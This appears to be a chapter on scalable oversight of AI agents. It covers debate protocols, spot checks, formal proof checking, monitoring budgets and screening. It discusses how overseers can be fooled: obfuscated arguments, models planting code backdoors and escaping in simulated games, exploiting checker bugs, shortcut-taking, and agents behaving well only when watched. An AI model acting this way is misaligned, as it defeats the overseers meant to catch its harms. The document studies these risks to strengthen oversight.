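Companies now run monitors over their agents' work every day, but an overseer can also ask the supervised system to make its work easier to check. The system might write out every step it took, or attach a proof that a simple program can test. This takes the system more computation but saves the overseer time. The hope is that it can greatly reduce the time per check, t, without lowering the detection probability, d.

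Some answers are already much easier to check than to find. Someone looking for the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,051 could try the primes in order and would succeed at the 23rd, which is 83. Anyone who sees the answer, 83 × 97, can check it with one multiplication. The gap grows quickly with the size of the number. Nobody has published a practical way to factor a well-chosen 600-digit number, but a computer can multiply its factors in an instant. Similarly, a developer may need days to find an input that crashes a program, but a reviewer can run that input in seconds.

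Other answers contain nothing that helps a reviewer check them. Suppose the coding company asks an AI system whether more than half of its 10,000 customer complaints report lost data, and the system answers "yes". To be certain, a reviewer has to redo the whole task by reading the complaints, which takes 167 hours at a minute each. It is often just as hard to check that something is absent. A reviewer can prove that a program has a bug by showing one crash, but can't prove that it has none with a single successful run.

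Computer scientists have studied this gap since the 1980s through interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it does not trust. They showed that a prover can rewrite the solution to any efficiently checkable problem so that three randomly chosen bits give the verifier some real evidence. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, explain why such results don't carry over directly to overseeing AI. The results require a mathematically exact definition of the task, and the main theorems become false once the task relies on a black box, a source of answers whose workings nobody can inspect. A person deciding whether a complaint reports lost data is a black box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues get around this problem by making two AI systems compete.

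### One disputed step out of 10,000

In debate, an oversight method proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges who is right. In the original theory, an honest debater might need an impossible amount of computing to win. A debate is "doubly efficient" if the honest debater needs little more computing than the task itself takes, and the judge needs far less.

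The simplest protocol in the 2023 paper has three steps.

1. Debater A carries out the task and writes down every step, including what it expects a person to say wherever the task calls for human judgement.
2. Debater B repeats the work and names one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge looks only at that step and the entries it depends on. If the step is correct, A wins, and otherwise B wins.

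Here is a version with eight complaints, where A wants the judge to believe that most of them report lost data.

| Complaint | Would a person say it reports lost data? | What A writes | A's running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| 2 | No | No | 1 |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| 5 | No | No | 3 |
| 6 | No | Yes | 4 |
| 7 | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| 8 | No | No | 5 |

The true total is four, which is not a majority, so A has to cheat somewhere. B names step 6. The judge reads the sixth complaint, sees that it doesn't mention lost data, and rules against A. If A had written "no" there and raised the total anyway, the judge would have needed to check only the addition. If A had been honest throughout, B could only have named a correct step and would have lost.

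With 10,000 complaints, the judge still reads one. A spot check of one complaint would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a single false entry, but B objects to that entry, so the judge knows which complaint to read. Each debater has to process all 10,000 complaints, so the AI work doubles, while the human work falls from 167 hours to a minute.

In a second version, A states the total at the halfway point, B says which half contains the error, and they repeat this on the disputed half, so A doesn't need to hand over the full record. Eight complaints take three rounds, and 10,000 take 14.

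The theorem behind the first protocol covers any task of T steps. The debaters need time proportional to about T log T, the number of human judgements does not grow with T, and an honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The theorem assumes that a person could check the complete written work given enough time, that the debaters can predict what people would say about any step, and that the judge's answers are right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit that the second assumption may overestimate AI systems. The paper extends the result to inconsistent judges, but leaves open what happens when people consistently get certain questions wrong.

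The extension to inconsistent judges uses the example of a review of research on caffeine and learning. One step is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, but people will disagree about whether some studies are flawed. A therefore gives a probability, say 75%, that a person would call a particular study flawed. If B objects, the judge asks a sample of people and checks whether about three quarters of them call it flawed.

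The sample has to be large. The number of answers in the published protocol is

192 × (150K)² × ln 100

where K is a limit on how strongly the final result can respond to small changes in people's answers. For K = 1 this comes to about 20 million answers, so a "constant" number of human judgements need not be a small one. Figures in proofs of this kind are usually very loose, and a version that the researchers checked by computer uses different ones, so 20 million is not a forecast of what a practical debate would need. K is the more serious limitation. It can be as large as the number of steps, and the protocol saves human effort only if K grows more slowly than the square root of that number.

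People judge debates only during training, when their verdicts serve as rewards. Once the system is in use, the overseer accepts A's answer unless B objects. The theorem shows that honesty is a winning strategy in this game, but not that training will find it.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Writing out every step can itself take a lot of work. For a large change to a program, A would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes recursive debate, which takes less work because A explains only what B challenges. For example, B might claim that a function returns a wrong value. A traces the function to defend it, B disputes one call to a software library, A cites the library's documentation, and B replies that the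 company's live servers run a different version. The judge can look up the version number without understanding the rest of the change.

Barnes and Christiano tried debates of this kind on questions about physics, with people as debaters and judges. In *Debate update*, they report that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

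Prime numbers give a simple example. Fast tests can show that a 600-digit number has factors without revealing them. Suppose A claims that such a number has no factors, and splits this into two claims, that it has no factor below some value X and that it has none above X. B has run the test and knows that at least one of these claims is false, but cannot tell which. If B could always tell, it could keep narrowing the range until it had factored the number. So B has to guess, which is no better than a spot check. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, B will probably object to a sound one and lose.

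The judge can't fix this by siding with B whenever B says it is sure there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest B could say the same about any long, correct argument. Honest arguments in the experiments were long too. One had reached about 30 statements when less than half of it was written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single statement to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano concluded that an overseer may only be able to trust an argument if random checking would find its flaws, either because the argument is short or because its conclusion would be wrong only if it had many flaws.

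Prover-estimator debate changes who has to find the flaw. The prover splits its claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives each a probability of being true, without having to challenge any of them. The prover then has to pick a probability it says is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate moves to that smaller claim, where the process repeats until a person judges the last one. The prover's reward is proportional to the estimator's error, provided the prover got the direction right.

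Suppose there are ten smaller claims, one of them is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false and the overall conclusion no chance of being true. The prover then has no good claim to challenge. If it picks one at random, it will probably pick a true claim, where the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If it obfuscates again one level down, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw neither side can find.

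An honest prover could suffer from this too, since an estimator can attack a sound argument by being slightly doubtful about everything. The protocol therefore needs what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. If each smaller claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be no more than ρε, for some modest number ρ. Their example is a claim that most studies support a drug. Suppose 40 of 60 do, so that overturning ten of the 40 would remove the majority. If each supporting study had a 25% chance of being wrong, the majority could in the worst case always be lost. That makes ρ = 4, so a 5% chance of error in each study changes the conclusion at most 20% of the time. An argument that fails if any one of 1,000 steps fails is far less stable.

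The honest prover loses if every available argument for a true claim is unstable. The protocol trades usefulness for safety in these cases because it provides no way to distinguish an unstable argument for a true claim from an unstable argument for a false one. The prover must also be able to determine correctly whether the smaller claims it makes are true.

The guarantees are weaker in practice than "comparable effort" suggests. The bound on the estimator's computing includes a factor of 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of smaller claims at each level. That factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten. The reward that separates honest from dishonest provers also shrinks with depth. With ρ = 4 and a depth of five, the honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/4,096, while the final round alone can give a reward of up to 1. Training would have to pick up that very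 weak signal. An earlier version of the paper also defined stability wrongly, which left an error in the main theorem. Three of the paper's current authors found and corrected the error.

### Doing without the second debater

Both kinds of debate need an opponent that is able and motivated to expose a false claim. In *How to Avoid Debate* (ICML 2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi doubt that overseers can count on having two equally able AI systems, one of them truthful. Two copies of one model would be equally able, but the research on correlated errors suggests that the second would overlook many of the first one's mistakes.

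They ask instead what an overseer can verify with a single prover. It cannot be everything. Other researchers had already proved that when a result depends on every one of the human answers being right, the verifier has to check them all. But many results can survive a few wrong answers, and for those Chen and colleagues construct protocols that need only spot checks. One works roughly like this:

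1. The AI system answers every question and sends the overseer a short cryptographic fingerprint of the full list. If it changes an answer later, the list will no longer match the fingerprint.
2. It supplies a short proof, also cryptographic, that its conclusion follows from the answers on the list.
3. The overseer picks entries at random, the system reveals them, and a person checks whether they are right.

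The order matters, because the system has to fix all its answers before it learns which ones a person will read. The number of checks then depends on how many answers it would have to falsify. For the 10,000 complaints, with a reader who recognises every false answer, the arithmetic is as follows:

| Complaints that really report lost data | False answers needed to claim a majority | Complaints to read for a 99% chance of finding a false answer |
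|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2,001 | 21 |
| 4,500 | 501 | 90 |
| 4,900 | 101 | About 450 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 9,900 |

In the top row, a person needs 21 minutes instead of 167 hours, but in the bottom row the method saves almost no time. A debate would need one human judgement in every row, as long as the second debater finds a false answer and points it out. An overseer who cannot rely on a second debater to do this needs more checks, and needs the most when the result is close.

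Chen and colleagues think it natural to assume that when people supply the answers, a result can survive a few wrong ones, since people make mistakes and a conclusion that one slip could reverse isn't worth much. They suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This guards against slips but cannot widen the margin of a close vote. If the reader recognises only half of the false answers, the number of checks in the top row rises from 21 to 44.

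This protocol is secure only against a system that cannot break the cryptography. Other protocols in the paper are secure even against a system with unlimited computing power, but they require more of the verifier. Another needs only a single query when the source of answers is a polynomial of low degree. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so checking one random point will almost always tell them apart, and the same idea works for more complicated curves. A database can be encoded as such a polynomial, but nobody knows how to encode a reviewer's opinion that way.

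### Debates and games between real models

Theorems describe what an ideal debater could do, but actual language models fall short of that ideal. In a small 2026 experiment, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about invented worlds. Both debaters had read a page describing the world. The judge had not, but could ask a limited number of factual questions of another copy of the model that had access to the page.

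Judges picked the dishonest debater more often when they could ask a few questions than when they could ask none. When the judge was also the 70-billion-parameter model, the dishonest debater won 1.9% of debates with no questions, 8.8% with one, 9.4% with two and 5.3% with five. The dishonest debater won none of the 39 debates with 20 questions, but that is too few debates to rule out a true rate of 5%. A much smaller judge did worse throughout, with the dishonest debater winning 18.6% of debates with no questions and 26.1% with two.

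There seem to have been two reasons. Sometimes the judge asked about a claim that the page neither supported nor contradicted, the copy with the page wrongly answered "no", and the judge turned against the honest side. That is mostly a fault in the experiment's fact checker. Other times the judge confirmed that something the dishonest debater had said was true, though it was irrelevant, and then trusted that debater's whole case. A real reviewer might well do the same. A poorly chosen check can be worse than none, and here the judge chose what to check, whereas in doubly-efficient debate the opponent does.

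In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied the broader question of how the odds change as the supervised system becomes more capable than its overseer. They had language models play four games against each other, in which one side, the Guard, stands for the overseer and the other, the Houdini, tries to defeat it.

They rated the players with Elo scores, which come from chess. A player rated E₁ should beat one rated E₂ with probability

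1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

so a 400-point advantage means winning about 10 times in 11. Each model received two ratings in each game, one as Guard and one as Houdini, based on how often it won. The researchers then plotted these against the model's general ability, using its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. From the fitted lines they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the Guard's general score were 400 points below the Houdini's.

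| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As five villagers, identify one hidden enemy by discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice that a short program contains a deliberate flaw | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping during five simulated months | 9.4% |

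Debate's 51.7% is little evidence of successful oversight at this gap, because a judge who tossed a coin would score 50%. It is by far the highest score, but random play almost never wins the other games.

The four percentages are estimates for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted weak model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. The chain succeeds only if every link does, so two links that each succeed 70% of the time give a chain that succeeds 49% of the time. For each game, Engels and colleagues used the number of links that gave the best result. The models played only single links, and the researchers calculated the percentages from those results, assuming that the fitted lines continue and that the links are independent.

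How the results change with capability may be more useful than the percentages. In the debates, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. The war game showed much the same pattern, but in the code game general ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. The stronger attackers were better at producing flaws that worked, not at hiding them, and that advantage should run out once nearly every attempt works.

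An overseer can't use these games to estimate a real failure rate. The models were acting, because the researchers had told them to deceive, and talking about an escape in a story is very different from carrying one out. The flaws in the code game only had to get past automated tests and a model, and were often obvious to people. In the debates, nobody wrote out every step and no judge checked a disputed one, though the theorems rely on both. The study did not test doubly-efficient debate, so its results aren't evidence against it.

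The gap is partly the overseer's choice, because a company that monitors its agent with a copy of the same model has a gap of zero. The estimates matter most when that copy isn't trustworthy and the best trustworthy model is much weaker.

### Seventeen million lines of proof

In mathematics, an overseer can sometimes check work that no person could read in full. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof came with a four-page note and no paper. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check it. At ten seconds a line, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 24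 years to read it.

The Lean community certified the proof as correct the next day. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Each step is so small that a program can test it without any insight. In Lean, a small program called the kernel makes the final decision, and its result doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, or whether the author was honest. The kernel checks every step and, if it works properly, detects every invalid one.

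The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things the community confirmed. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools showed that the final theorem was exactly the one in Mathlib. Several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

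In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes repeating the work on his university's computers. All 175,187 files compiled. The results relied on no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms, and a second kernel found no errors in the nearly 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results they depend on. A few days later, a colleague of Alpöge's posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

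There were multiple checkers because a kernel can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some began to worry that exploiting such a bug would be easier for an AI system than writing a proof. Breitner has not seen an AI system try this without a person asking it to, but he built a checker with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. The community ran this checker on Alpöge's files.

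Checking the proof was far quicker than understanding it. Rubinstein has been preparing an explanation for human readers with the help of three AI systems. By 22 November it was 265 pages long and still assumed 13 statements that the Lean code proves. An overseer who only needs to know whether a theorem is true can do without the explanation.

### Why few tasks have a statement this exact

Even in Lean, someone has to check that the theorem in the code is the one people care about. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, advises readers to run several tests before relying on AI-written Lean code. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quotes the post's finding that for around 38 of 290 theorems the code does not even state the paper's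 main result. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. In one paper OpenAI claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in the accompanying code is only a corollary from the paper. A reader who checked only that the code compiled would have learned nothing about whether the main result was right.

A proof therefore moves the human check from the work to the specification, the statement of what the work should achieve. This saves a lot of checking when the specification is short and many people have already examined it, as with the Riemann hypothesis. Most software has no such specification, and even sorting a list takes some care to specify. Requiring only that the output be in order isn't enough, because a program that returns an empty list would pass. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. A new feature for the coding company's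 customers might need hundreds of such conditions. Someone would have to write them for that feature alone, and if the agent wrote them, a person would have to check them.

Some requirements can't be stated exactly. A contract is good if a court would read it the way both parties meant it, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Whether a reply to a customer is helpful or a code comment is clear also depends on people's judgment. Researchers designed debate for these tasks, since it needs a person to answer one small question at a time, without a definition of what makes the answer right.

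Other requirements are exact but concern the wrong thing. A proof that a deletion command works correctly would not have saved PocketOS's database, because the command worked as designed and the mistake was running it. The company could have asked for a narrower proof, for example that no set of permissions given to an agent allows it to delete live data. A computer can check a rule like that for every action while taking up almost no reviewer time, but only after a person has thought of the rule and described the company's systems accurately enough for the proof to apply to them.

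## How large should an oversight budget be, and how should it be spent?

The coding company chose its budget of 3,600 minutes of review a day, and it could change that by hiring more or fewer reviewers. The usual economic rule is to keep adding checks until the next one would cost more than the harm it is expected to prevent.

Suppose a reviewer costs $60 an hour and each review takes thirty minutes, so a review costs $30. A review catches a harmful action 90% of the time, early enough to prevent the damage. If one action in 100,000 is harmful and does $1 million of damage, reviewing an action at random prevents $9 of expected harm, so the review isn't worth buying. If the damage is $10 million, the review prevents $90 of expected harm and is well worth buying. Reviewing all 10,000 of the day's actions would then be worth the money too, but it would take 5,000 hours of reviewer time a day.

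With random checks, then, the company should review either everything or nothing. A budget in between makes sense only if each additional check is worth less than the one before. That happens when the company fixes the faults that checks reveal, because fewer problems are left to find. It also happens when reviewers start with the most dangerous actions and work down.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, derive where reviewers working down such a list should stop. In their model, a reviewer glances at an AI's draft and estimates the chance π that it contains an error. An error that escapes costs K, an hour of the reviewer's attention costs θ, and κ measures how fast review removes the remaining risk. The draft deserves a review only if

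π > θ / (κ × K)

Above that threshold, riskier drafts deserve longer reviews. Suppose an escaped error costs $10,000, an hour of review costs $60, and half an hour removes 90% of the risk, which makes κ about 4.6 per hour. The threshold is then 0.13%, and a draft with a 1% chance of error should get about 27 minutes of review.

In the model, θ is the cost of the delay that a review causes to everything else in the queue, so it rises when reviewers are busy. If a backlog raises it to $600, the threshold becomes 1.3% and the same draft gets no review. When Bartolucci and Vivo made risky drafts more common in one calculated example, the extra work raised the threshold from 10.6% to 32.9%, so reviewers passed more drafts unchecked just as the risk grew. These reviewers are already making the best use of too little time, so telling them to be more thorough would only lengthen the queue.

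The budget also needs some slack. In another of their examples, AI drafts cut the average human time per task from 60 minutes to 51, including later repairs. But a few errors escape review and take hours to repair, which delays every task behind them. As a result, tasks wait longer than they would with manual work, unless manual work would keep the team busy more than about 76% of the time.

### Harm to outsiders, and harm without a limit

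K in the formula is the loss to whoever sets the budget. If the coding company bears only a tenth of the damage its agent does and its customers bear the rest, its threshold is ten times too high from society's point of view. This affects a draft with a 1% chance of error in the same way as the backlog, and it lasts all year.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) give a general version of this argument in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model, each company adds checks until the cost of one more equals the company's share of the harm that check would prevent. A company that bears only part of the harm therefore checks less than would be best for everyone, and a company that bears none doesn't check at all. Checking also produces tools and safety knowledge that other companies can use without paying. Catalini and colleagues therefore favour strict liability and compulsory insurance, which give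 companies a reason to check more by making them pay for more of the harm.

The rule also fails if the possible harm has no limit. Suppose a $1 million failure has a 1% chance of happening in a year, a $10 million failure has a 0.1% chance, and so on. Each size then adds $10,000 to the expected annual harm. The total is $40,000 if the company counts failures up to $1 billion, but it grows without limit if the company keeps including larger ones. Past losses can't settle where to stop, because the largest failures haven't happened yet. The company's own finances can't settle it either, because they limit only what its owners can lose. If the company is worth $50 million, its owners lose at most that much in a $10 billion disaster, and other people bear the rest.

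### Coverage falls as output grows

A budget that was large enough last year may be too small now. If output doubles while the budget and the length of each review stay the same, coverage halves. With thirty-minute reviews, the company covers 1.2% of 10,000 actions but only 0.6% of 20,000.

The company may not notice that its reviewers are missing more harmful actions. If the amount of work doubles but the share of harmful actions and the amount of review stay the same, reviewers will find just as many harmful actions as before, while about twice as many get through.

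Hiring more reviewers only helps if it keeps pace with the workload. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which studies overloaded reviewers in settings such as patent offices, courts and academic journals, points out that hiring increases capacity linearly at best, while the workload can compound. Suppose the company's output doubles every year and it hires ten more reviewers every year. After five years, it has 60 reviewers for 320,000 actions a day, and coverage has fallen from 1.2% to about 0.2%. It would need 320 reviewers to keep coverage at 1.2%.

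The paper proposes capping the amount of work that may enter review. Each submission gets a score for how much attention it will demand, based on counting rather than judging its quality, and work above the cap has to take a separate route. This gives submitters a reason to demand less of reviewers' attention, which they could otherwise use without consequence to themselves.

### Competitive pressure to check less

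A developer that wants to check more may still fear falling behind. In *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, Tallinn and Ngo argue that once AI systems make better strategic decisions than people, a system that doesn't have to wait for human decisions will be faster than closely supervised competitors. They see a limited precedent in high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell faster than any person could approve. In the Flash Crash of 2010, such programs entered a feedback loop that crashed prices within minutes. Tallinn and Ngo class this as an accident because the programs were simple and had no aims of their own.

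Catalini and colleagues divide tasks by how cheaply an AI system can do them and how cheaply a person can verify the result. In their model, the cost of verification rises with the verifier's wage and with the time it takes to learn whether the result was right, and falls with the verifier's experience. A compiler reveals an error in milliseconds, but a bad investment may take years to show. AI's early commercial successes, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, produced output that users could check in seconds. The danger is in tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, where a company profits by using the system anyway.

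They expect this group of tasks to grow. More computing makes automation cheaper, while people gain experience slowly and may gain less of it if AI takes over the routine work beginners learn from. Experts' wages can also rise faster than their speed. An expert who checks twice as fast for three times the wage makes each check cost 50% more. However, this forecast follows largely from the assumption that computing keeps growing while human experience does not. The model doesn't estimate how fast either cost is changing.

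One objection is that AI can also make verification cheaper. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect future AI systems to do many compliance tasks cheaply and on their own. If they are right, careful developers will give up less speed and money than Tallinn and Ngo fear. In their LawAI summary, *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, they concede that it is hard to predict when this will happen or how quickly costs will fall.

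Catalini and colleagues answer the objection by calling AI-led verification an illusion. An AI checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks, so more work appears verified while less of it is sound. Shared blind spots are real, but their very large effect in the model is an assumption. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the automated check stopped far more of them than people did, which is evidence against their argument for at least one kind of harm. The stronger reply to the objection is that a company that bears none of the harm has no reason to buy even a cheap check.

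Tallinn and Ngo hope that developers will cooperate on safety, because a misaligned system could hurt all of them. In their example, self-driving car companies compete over driving data, but only a tiny part of it records crashes and moments when a person had to take the wheel. Sharing that part would prevent serious failures without giving away much of a company's lead. They also suggest that users could supply some of the missing supervision by reporting when a system misunderstood them or acted without instructions.

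### When extra monitoring only adds work

The rule for setting the budget assumes that a little more checking prevents a little more harm. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, study a case where a little more checking may prevent none. A regulator commits to a detection technology, and a firm decides whether to adopt a harmful practice. A firm that is caught and punished can pay to redesign the practice, and the regulator must then detect the new version.

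The game can settle in one of three ways: the firm complies from the start, causes harm until the regulator recognises the practice, or keeps redesigning the practice forever. Better monitoring can stop the endless redesign, but only above a certain level of investment. Below that level, extra investment lets the regulator catch more violations but also gives it more work, and may not reduce the total harm.

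For example, suppose each version of a harmful practice earns the firm $1 million a day and costs $5 million to design. If the regulator needs ten days to recognise a version, each redesign makes a profit of $5 million. The regulator then doubles its staff and needs only six days. Each redesign still makes a profit of $1 million, so the firm continues. The regulator now closes about 61 cases a year instead of 37, but the practice goes on every day as before. If the regulator could recognise each version in four days, redesign would lose money and the firm would stop.

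An overseer at six days would find that slightly more monitoring doesn't reduce harm, and might cut the budget when it was just short of the level where more monitoring starts to work. Das and colleagues found a similar jump at the audit rate where lying stops being worthwhile. Jin and colleagues add that the threshold rises if the firm can use AI to make redesign cheaper. *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, a companion article for lawyers, applies the idea to phishing, robocalls and investment scams, where offenders constantly change their methods.

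The firm in this model calculates its profits, but training alone could produce a similar result in an AI system that makes no such calculation. This could happen if a developer penalises one shortcut at a time and each penalty leads the system to a slightly different shortcut. The developer should then measure how often the system takes shortcuts of any kind, because the number caught and fixed could rise even if the system takes shortcuts as often as before.

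### Which actions deserve a review?

Most overseers have to start from the budget they have. They can get more out of it by ranking actions by the harm a review would prevent, which depends on the stakes and on whether anyone can undo the action, as well as on how likely it is to be wrong. Here are three kinds of action with hypothetical figures:

| Action | Chance it is harmful | Damage if harmful | Expected harm prevented by a $30 review |
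|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting live data | 0.1% | $500,000 | $450 |
| Emailing a customer | 0.5% | $2,000 | $9 |
| Editing code in a test environment | 2% | $100 | $1.80 |

The action most likely to go wrong is the least worth reviewing, and only the deletions justify the cost of a review. The company might do even better by making deletions reversible. If an undo window cut the damage from a wrong deletion to $1,000, a review would prevent only 90 cents of harm on average, and the reviewers could work on something else.

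Shi and DiFranzo would give extra attention to consequential actions that are hard to reverse, to uncertain ones, and to those that affect people other than the user. Public information offers little help in judging whether an action can be reversed. Only two of the 63 documents they examined clearly showed how to recover from a wrong action.

### Screening, with a reserve of spot checks

Ranking by type still leaves the company with many actions of the same type. A cheap automated screen can check each one and escalate the suspicious ones to people. Suppose it flags 1.2% of ordinary actions and 60% of harmful ones. Out of 10,000 actions it flags about 120, which is the number of thirty-minute reviews the company has time for. The reviewers recognise 90% of the harmful actions they see, so effective coverage is 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%. With random reviews it was 1.08%, so the screen makes the same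 reviewers 50 times as effective.

It does nothing, however, for a harmful action that it never flags. Effective coverage of such harm falls from 1.08% to zero, because reviewers now look only at flagged actions. The company can repair some of this by keeping a fifth of its reviews, 24 a day, for spot checks:

| Use of 120 thirty-minute reviews | Harm the screen flags 60% of the time | Harm the screen never flags |
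|---|---|---|
| All on random actions | 1.08% | 1.08% |
| All on flagged actions | 54% | 0% |
| 96 on flagged actions, 24 on random ones | About 43% | 0.22% |

This is an inefficient way to stop harm directly. The company gives up almost 11 percentage points of coverage of the harm the screen can flag, and gains 0.22 points of coverage of the harm it never flags. That trade reduces total harm only if the harm the screen never flags is at least about 50 times as great in total as the harm it can flag. The loss of coverage is probably smaller than this, because the reviewers could skip the 24 least suspicious flags, which are the least likely to be real, instead of a random 24.

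The better reason for the reserve is that it helps the company discover flaws the screen misses. If one action in 1,000 has a flaw that the screen never flags, 24 spot checks a day will find about eight of these actions in a year, the first after six or seven weeks. The company can then improve the screen, which might catch most such flaws from then on. Without spot checks, the company might never learn of the flaw. But if the flaw occurs in only one action in 100,000, the spot checks have about an 8% chance of finding any in a year.

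Even if a year of these spot checks finds nothing, the company can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one action in 2,600 has a hidden flaw, which could still mean nearly four flawed actions a day. The reserve is also a weak deterrent. At 0.22% coverage, an agent that weighed its chances of being caught would behave well only if the penalty were more than 460 times the gain from misbehaving.

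Coverage depends heavily on which actions the company samples from. If only 500 of the 10,000 actions change anything, as in the earlier example, and the company draws its 24 spot checks from those, effective coverage of hidden harm among them rises from 0.22% to about 4.3%. At that level, I expect most companies that could suffer serious losses would find the reserve worth keeping. A company that can't sort its actions as reliably might keep a smaller reserve and treat it as a test of the screen.

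Effective coverage can also fall below 54%. If output doubles, or if the screen starts to flag 2.4% of ordinary actions, the reviewers face 240 flags and can read only half of them, so effective coverage drops to 27%. This is why Jin and colleagues conclude that when human review is the bottleneck, the false-positive rate matters as much as how intensively the overseer monitors. The reviewers may not keep up their 90% either, since radiologists missed far more cancers when cancers were rare. If one action in 100,000 is harmful, a harmful one appears among the flags about every 17 days, after some 2,000 false alarms.

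### Why past catches are a poor guide

A company will want to direct its reviews to where it has found problems before. New York City did this with inspections for illegally divided homes, which are a fire hazard. Inspectors following up complaints had found conditions bad enough to order residents to leave in 13% of cases. After the city's analysts began predicting where the worst buildings were, the figure rose above 70%.

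Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, cite this success but show how such a policy can fail over time. In their model, risk switches between low and high without the overseer seeing it, and violations are possible only when risk is high. Catching a violation proves that risk is high, while a check that finds nothing is evidence that risk is low. Without checks, the overseer learns nothing about the risk.

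An overseer that checks only when the latest data make a check worthwhile does no better in the long run than one that ignores the data. It stops checking when things look safe, and then can't see them getting worse. The data help only if the overseer keeps doing some checks in order to learn from them. New York's hit rate doesn't contradict this, because it measures only what inspectors found in the buildings they visited.

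These exploratory checks can also reduce violations when the people under inspection adapt to the overseer. An overseer who wants information has its own reason to keep checking after a quiet period, so it needs less of the commitment that the inspection game calls for. But if the people under inspection can see the same data and work out what the overseer believes, they adjust continually and the benefit disappears. This suggests hiding from the agent both the results of spot checks and how those results change the next day's priorities.

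### An experiment with very light spot checks

Overseers can also save time by asking the system for specific claims and checking only some of them. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, tested this with two copies of GPT-4.1. One played a trader who proposed financial positions, and the other a risk manager who approved or rejected them. With each proposal, the trader submitted up to four claims in a fixed format, about matters such as whether the position was a hedge and whether its risk was within the limit. The risk manager audited 30% of proposals and checked one, two or all four types of claim, depending on the version of the experiment. Each version ran five times, with 200 proposals per run.

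| Claims checked in each audit | Audits that found a problem | Approved proposals that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 22% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 26% | 1.0% |

Checking one claim led to no more bad approvals than checking four. Bańka and Chudziak suggest that the threat of a random check was enough to keep the trader honest about all its claims.

The results don't fit that explanation well. If claims were false as often as in the full audits, checking one of the four at random should have exposed a problem in at least 6.5% of audits, or about 20 out of 300, but the risk manager found none. Deterrence could explain this only if the lightest audits deterred the trader most. In a related test, bad approvals also stayed below 1% when the risk manager never audited, so there was little misbehaviour for audits to prevent. The researchers say deception was more common without audits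 when the trader had more to gain from it, but they give no figure.

The experiment better supports the idea that checkable claims let an overseer approve more proposals. About half the proposals were close to the limits but within them. The risk manager approved at most 9% of these when the trader submitted no claims, and more than 96% with claims.

The setting was also easy. Every audit had access to the exact truth, each proposal was independent of the others, and both sides used the same model with fixed instructions. A coding company's reviewers must work out the truth for themselves, and they can't reduce the quality of a program to four fields in a form.

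### When should the checks happen?

A restaurant that knows when it will be inspected can clean its kitchen for that day only. Varas et al. raise this possibility in *Optimal Dynamic Monitoring* and cite evidence from Jin and Leslie (2003) that random inspections improve restaurant hygiene. Similarly, an AI agent that could tell when its work was being reviewed could behave well only at those times.

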